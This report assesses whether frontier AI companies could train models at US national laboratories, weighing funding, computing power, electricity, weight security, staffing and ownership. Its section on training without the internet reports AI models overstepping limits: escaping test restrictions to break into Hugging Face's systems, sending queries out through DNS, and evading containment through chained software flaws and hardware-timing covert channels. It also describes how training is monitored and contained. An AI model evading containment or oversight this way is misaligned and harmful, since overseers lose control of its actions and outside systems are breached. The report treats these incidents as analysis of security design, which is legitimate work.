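In March 2026 DOE invited research teams to apply for another $293 million. As Lockwood understands it, DOE took this money from its offices' research budgets and then had the offices compete to get it back. DOE's slides show that six offices were behind the call, including the Office of Science and the office that cleans up old nuclear sites, and that each had its own topics. This fits Lockwood's account, but a programme with new money could have had the same structure.

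In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the government was making more than $5 billion in commitments to expand the mission (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). That is about eight times the two earlier packages combined, so those packages can't account for most of it. This doesn't refute Lockwood, because a commitment can run over several years and can include money that agencies would have spent anyway, and the mission had by then started to draw in departments other than DOE. To show that the $5 billion was new money, the government would have to publish which budgets it came from and what those budgets had paid for before.

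The two early funding packages totaled $613 million, roughly the price of El Capitan, and DOE had to divide the money among hundreds of researchers. On that budget, DOE could not easily buy 100,000 AI chips by itself. This may be why it is willing to give companies a share of machines that it would once have paid for and controlled alone.

In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion of their own AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, DOE's hub for working with industry and universities. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. That leaves about $700 million from the other eight, which include Google and Anthropic.

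These pledges are worth less than the same amount in cash, because a company can value its credits at the price it charges customers, which may be well above its cost of providing the computing. In July, Microsoft broke down a separate $60 million commitment into $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. Researchers who use such credits run their work in a company's data centre. The pledges expand what scientists can do with AI, but they do not lead any company to train its models at a laboratory.

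In return, companies get some influence and a good deal of contact with the laboratories. By July, 157 of the consortium's more than 340 members were private companies. Large teams applying for the $293 million had to include an industry partner, and more companies than universities or laboratories took part in the first 278 projects. Lockwood found it unclear what the companies stood to gain from the research itself, particularly since DOE asked them for binding letters of commitment.

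Anthropic's inclusion on the list is surprising because the deadline for agencies to stop using its technology had passed about six weeks earlier. It suggests that the White House, which announced the pledges, no longer wanted to exclude the company entirely from DOE research.

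## What frontier training would need, compared with what the laboratories have done

No deal made since 2025 brings a company's frontier training run to a national laboratory. Several people have proposed something close to that, but most of them want DOE's land or a weapons laboratory's level of security more than the laboratory itself.

A company's model would be proprietary work, so the best precedents are the paid and shared machines at Oak Ridge. The classified machines are also relevant because some of the proposals would protect model weights in a similar way, although the weights would not be a government secret.

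### Which proposals want a laboratory

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) was the first to offer laboratory sites. Its 2025 request for information listed 16 sites, most of them national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Sandia. DOE advertised access to power, "secure locations" and collaboration with its researchers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the plan and also wanted the laboratories to share data and computing with private firms, which goes well beyond leasing them land (FDD 2025).

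Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) also recommended leasing land from DOE or the Defense Department, but mainly to save time. A developer on federal land can avoid state and local zoning, which often takes years.

The Institute for Progress's plan does not depend on the national laboratories. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, the institute's Tim Fist proposes zones for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each, on federal land, at retiring coal plants or wherever else companies could build quickly. The government would speed up permits and give priority to the zones' orders for turbines and transformers. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models against the best foreign hackers. Eight agencies, including DOE, would help them, for example by writing security specifications or trying to break in.

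Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI would give DOE a larger role. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they conclude that if one department oversaw a national project, it would probably have to be DOE. They suggest that DOE could sponsor a consortium of federally funded research centres, the legal category that includes most of the laboratories. But they say DOE has "limited experience" with the kind of supercomputer that trains modern AI. Most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, so the Harrises would limit the government's role to supervision and monitoring things like security. They want a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and research offices far from big cities.

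The Harrises were partly responding to *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Situational Awareness* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task, may well arrive before 2030. Aschenbrenner expected the government to respond with something like a new Manhattan Project. His forecast is about who would take control of AI and depends little on the choice of site.

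The main proposals of 2026 are about control too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to a few oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees and treats such calls as a familiar reaction to new technology. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have DOE's laboratories help set hazard levels for AI models, much as DOE already does for nuclear facilities. That would use the laboratories' expertise without moving training to them.

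So only DOE and FDD specifically wanted laboratory sites, and both had in mind data centres that companies would build for themselves.

### Computing power

The amount of computing a machine can put into training a model is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the training time. The table uses 40% of peak speed and a training time of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Peak speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. For Solstice, this gives 100,000 chips × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 8 × 10²⁶ operations.

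| Machine | Chips | Peak operations per chip per second | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4's reported cluster, for comparison | 25,000 | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Lux | about 4,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Frontier | about 37,600 | 0.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Solstice, if completed as announced | 100,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
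| A 5-gigawatt site with Solstice's chips | about 2.5 million | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

These figures are rough. The GPT-4 row is based on Nvidia's older A100 chips, and the last row is based on 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The figures are also for one user with the whole machine, which no laboratory has offered a company.

On these assumptions, El Capitan could have trained GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, in less than three weeks. Lux could also train such a model if its operators ran nothing else on it for 100 days.

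Leading models have since become much larger. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Venado would need about 15 years to perform that many. Solstice could do so in nine weeks, or less with the newer chips that NVIDIA now plans to use. According to ANS's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers*, Solstice will be the largest AI supercomputer in the laboratory complex. It would therefore be the first laboratory machine on the scale of a 2025 frontier run, but it has no start date, and frontier runs will be larger by the time it opens.

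### Electricity

Power is a better guide to where frontier training is going. In July 2025 Anthropic expected to use a 2-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. Solstice would need perhaps 200 megawatts, 4% of the 2028 figure, and would take almost seven years to do what the 5-gigawatt data centre could do in 100 days.

Lockwood says that 50 megawatts sounds big to the government but not to industry, and the laboratories' own figures support this. A 5-gigawatt site would need almost 60 times as much power as Livermore's upgraded computing centre can supply.

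Anthropic had a reason to emphasise large numbers, since it was asking the government for faster permits. The Institute for Progress also uses 5 gigawatts, but its figure isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic cites the institute's earlier work as one source for its estimate. Even if the real requirement is half as large, it will be more than ten times what Solstice would draw.

DOE's projects on this scale are private campuses at old enrichment plants. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with SoftBank's SB Energy and the utility AEP Ohio for a data centre campus of about 10 gigawatts at Portsmouth, twice what Anthropic wanted for 2028. The Paducah campus, at 1.8 gigawatts, would have slightly less than Anthropic wanted for 2027. Both projects are better evidence about DOE as a landlord than about its laboratories.

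A developer might spread one run over several sites. The largest clusters already span more than one data centre, according to rebuilding.tech. The weapons laboratories' classified network lets staff in New Mexico run jobs in California, but training a single model across both sites would require synchronising thousands of chips over that distance. Each additional site would also be another place where the weights could be stolen.

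### Building it in time

Anthropic estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes up to two years, so a developer would have needed nearly all its permits by the end of 2026 to open one in 2028. New power plants typically wait another four to six years for permission to connect to the grid, though a site can start at partial capacity if it generates some of its own power.

Building on federal land avoids some of these delays but triggers federal environmental review, which can itself take years. rebuilding.tech criticises President Biden's 2025 order on leasing federal land for lacking a comprehensive plan to deal with this problem. World Nuclear News' *US national labs identified as potential AI sites* reports that in March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright moved to ease the permitting rules for construction at the laboratories. Even so, the full Paducah campus is not due until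 2031, though DOE had hoped to start operations at its sites by the end of 2027.

Equipment could be a harder problem. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out until after 2030. Fist wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put national defence orders ahead of others. A president could use that power as easily for a data centre in Texas as for one at Oak Ridge, so it gives developers no particular reason to choose a laboratory.

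Lux is the best evidence that a laboratory can move quickly, since it entered service 13 months after it was announced. But it is small, and Oak Ridge already had an organisation ready to run it. Lockwood also thinks laboratories have less incentive to hurry than AI companies. If Frontier opens late, a few scientists wait six to 12 months for a record-breaking simulation, while a delay of a few months in the AI industry can cost a fortune. This is true of most laboratory computing, but less so of a project with a paying tenant who could demand penalties for lateness. An Agreement for Commercializing Technology is the standard DOE contract most likely to allow such penalties.

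### Months of uninterrupted use

A training run uses its chips continuously. If one fails, engineers usually have to restart from the last checkpoint, so they need spare parts and somebody on call at night. The supercomputer centres know how to do this, but they have much less experience of giving one customer most of a machine for months.

A hundred days on all of Frontier would use 27% of its hours for the year, about twice what all its industrial projects together used in 2024. The closest match in length is Livermore's offer to GE of six months on part of its Sierra computer. The closest match for exclusive use is the few weeks on Red Storm that Sandia gave another part of the government, the Missile Defense Agency, in an emergency.

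AI companies also interrupt training. In September 2026, OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks after one of its models reached the internet through a badly configured server, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). An outage of that length at a laboratory therefore need not ruin a training run. But OpenAI stopped because of its own model and decided when to resume. A laboratory's tenant would not have that control over a shutdown like the one at Los Alamos in 2004.

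### Protecting the weights

In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published a widely used scale for the security of model weights. Security Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professional hackers who choose easy targets, Level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and Level 4 the routine operations of leading intelligence services. Level 5, or SL5, should stop even the most capable of those services when they make the theft a top priority.

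The Harrises think that superintelligence would almost certainly need SL5. They say its requirements include completely isolating the network, inspecting devices frequently, and disabling most communication in the hardware itself. Developers would also have to guard against side channels, which are accidental leaks through, for example, timing or electrical signals. For the most important components, someone would have to prove mathematically that the hardware does only what it should. A former Mossad officer told the Harrises that reaching SL5 would be "really hard".

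Lux falls far short of SL5 because its users log in from outside and it shares storage with Frontier. Livermore's classified computing centre has much more of what SL5 requires, especially an isolated network and strict limits on what can leave. That is the best argument for involving a weapons laboratory, although the centre has experience only with government secrets.

A classified machine would still have some of the weaknesses that worry the Harrises, because laboratories buy their computers from commercial suppliers. One example is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server and keeps working when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of them, and the Harrises expect China to try to compromise it. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed protection was to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed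 machine. Neither DOE nor anyone else who wants the latest AI chips has that control.

RAND's levels mainly address theft, but a rival government might prefer to stop a training run. The Harrises took former special forces operators to a data centre, and one described an attack costing $20,000–30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. The report redacts the method, so outside experts cannot judge whether it would work. If it would, a fenced federal site with armed guards might help, though the Harrises also say that simple, cheap additions to a building would block the easiest versions.

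Some secrets would be in the researchers' heads. According to the Harrises, one researcher can explain to another in ten minutes a training method that saves billions of dollars. A laboratory could secure the weights and still leave such knowledge exposed if the researchers stayed in San Francisco. The Harrises would therefore move the researchers to remote, secure sites as well, which is a much bigger demand than renting a better data centre.

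### Training without the internet

OpenAI has shown that frontier training can continue without a live internet connection, which a classified machine can't offer. Until recently, this isolation looked like a serious obstacle because developers increasingly train models as agents that search the web and use other online tools.

OpenAI changed its methods after a failure in July 2026, when models in a cybersecurity test escaped their restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement as an "offline world", in which models search a stored copy of the web. A laboratory could probably do the same by sending a copy to its classified side, since Livermore can already transfer files in that direction.

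OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the wider system. A 2026 Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, describes three barriers around a model in training: a sandbox that limits what the model can access, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A central control room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

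In the September incident, a model working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. On a physically separate classified network, the questions could not have reached the chatbot.

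OpenAI has not adopted complete isolation. Kitson reports that the company considers it impractical for now because some of its monitoring and testing needs outside connections. A laboratory would have to bring those tools inside and find staff who were allowed to use them. The gap is still smaller than it was a year ago, when developers might reasonably have said they needed live web access to train competitively.

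The two kinds of isolation also have different purposes. OpenAI wants to keep a model from getting out, while Livermore wants to keep spies from getting in and people from taking secrets home. OpenAI told its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and some of them escaped by combining several software flaws. Others passed messages between supposedly separate machines by manipulating hardware timing. The weapons software that physicists run has never done anything like this. A laboratory could therefore learn about containment from an AI company, even though it knows far more about handling secrets.

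OpenAI's isolation is also temporary. Once staff begin using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Moving a model from training to office use is simple enough for a company, but on a classified system, reviewers would first have to clear the weights, which they have no way of reading.

### Who would do the work

Most of the people who know how to train frontier models work for companies. Many are not US citizens, so any system that required DOE clearances would exclude a large part of the workforce.

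The Harrises regard Chinese employees as a serious risk because the Chinese government can pressure their families, and they claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab. That claim rests on interviews with unnamed officials and insiders, so it is hard to check. But they accept that the United States needs foreign researchers. They would expand Limited Access Authorizations, which let foreigners at the laboratories see some classified material without a full clearance, and create a faster vetting process for AI staff that uses more data than the government's.

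Fist asks for less than this, only a quick background check for people with access to sensitive hardware or data. That might be enough if a machine held only a company's own model. The law would not require clearances, and foreign staff could work there after a check, as they do at Oak Ridge today. The severity of the staffing problem therefore depends largely on whether the project is classified. A company could keep its foreign researchers by keeping the project unclassified, but it would lose the protection that made a weapons laboratory attractive.

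Pay is another difficulty. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who worked at NERSC before joining Microsoft, calls the workforce the biggest hurdle for any government attempt to match the AI industry. The report that prompted the critique had suggested that "mission-driven" public employees would be more affordable. Lockwood thinks no such people exist in AI, and expects experts to keep leaving the government until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a culture that supports its best performers.

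Elsewhere, Lockwood advises laboratories to plan for constant turnover, or to use sabbaticals and joint appointments so that people can earn more without leaving for good. Either approach might work for a scientific computing group, but both would be risky for a training run in which a handful of people understand why the last attempt failed.

A company could bring its own staff, as Eli Lilly does at Argonne. This would largely solve the pay problem, because the company would set the salaries. It also fits with Lockwood's other views, since Lockwood criticises the idea that the government should build its own chips, data centres and models, and defends DOE's practice of working through contractors and suppliers. The laboratory would still need enough experts of its own to secure the machine and judge what the company was doing, but far fewer than it would need to build a rival to GPT-6.

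Some researchers would also refuse to move. The Harrises admit that people used to life in San Francisco might dislike a remote site with constant surveillance, but they suspect many of the best researchers would go because they consider the work a calling. That may be true in a national emergency, but it seems less likely when a company just wants a more secure place to train its next product.

### Money and politics

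According to the Harrises, the large cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That is equal to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary spending, and the Harrises expect a national project to cost considerably more each year. DOE's first two funding packages for the Genesis Mission came to about 0.2% of the $300 billion.

Lockwood therefore sees no sense in the government training frontier models alongside industry, which would be "really expensive, even by government standards". Lockwood also calls the government "flaky", citing budget swings of 8%. That figure comes from an article about the National Science Foundation, so it isn't direct evidence about DOE, but DOE depends on the same annual votes in Congress. The Harrises share the concern and want their project's funding not to expire at the end of each year.

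Company money would solve much of this. The Harrises would let private investors fund the development of AI and earn a return from any model that the project could safely sell. Lux already does a modest version of this, with a company helping to pay for the machine and buying some of the time on it. The Harrises would have the government pay for the security and oversight that investors have little reason to fund. Nobody has tested that arrangement at a laboratory, and it would leave security exposed to the budget swings that Lockwood complains about.

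A merger of the leading developers into one national project looks unlikely for other reasons. The largest companies are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their AI teams are closely integrated with the rest of the business. A takeover would face years of lawsuits and angry shareholders. American governments of both parties have also generally preferred private competition to public ownership.

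The US government could get what it wants more easily without full ownership, by imposing security rules, vetting key staff, restricting who may use a model or buying a stake in a company. Some researchers call this gradual approach "soft nationalisation" and expect the government to turn to full ownership only as a last resort. One objection is that the obstacles to full ownership are political and frightened governments can overcome them quickly, since a disaster involving AI might change opinions in weeks.

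The argument about takeovers doesn't rule out training at a laboratory, because a company can rent a site without giving up its independence. But it suggests the government is less likely to gather the best researchers and chips in one secret place, as it did with scientists at Los Alamos in 1943. Under soft nationalisation, the government would probably send inspectors to the companies' own data centres and set security rules for them. The laboratories could help write the rules and test the models, which they already have some experience with.

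### Owning and selling the model

Ownership is one of the easier requirements to meet on paper, because a company that pays in full can keep its results. Oak Ridge now sells proprietary time on Lux in amounts large enough to train a serious model. But no company is known to have trained a frontier model under those terms, and the clauses on leftover files and public reports would need to be rewritten before one could.

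DOE's own AI programmes, by contrast, tend to favour sharing models. Under a 2025 law, DOE is to set up a public-private consortium that builds AI models for science from the laboratories' data. eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models* reports that these models must be provided to the scientific community. A developer that accepted public money or data on such terms could not keep the model to itself. A company paying for its own run would want a contract that kept the run completely separate from the public programme.

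A commercial model also has to run outside the laboratory. Anthropic expects companies to run finished models in many smaller data centres close to their users, because customers want quick answers. Each data centre needs a copy of the weights, so however well a laboratory protected the model during training, a thief could wait for the release and try the least secure data centre.

OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos is the only public case of frontier weights moving between a company and a classified laboratory machine, and it was in the easier direction, into the laboratory. A model trained on an isolated but unclassified system could be taken out more freely, perhaps in a locked briefcase like the one used for OpenAI's weights. DOE has no public procedure for removing such a model, but one would be much simpler to write than a procedure for a model that had been on the same machine as warhead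 data.

Training at a laboratory would therefore protect a commercial model mainly in the months before its release. That protection can be valuable, because a rival that stole the weights during those months could catch up before the developer had sold anything. A model that was never released could stay protected for longer, but its developer would need another way to pay for the site.
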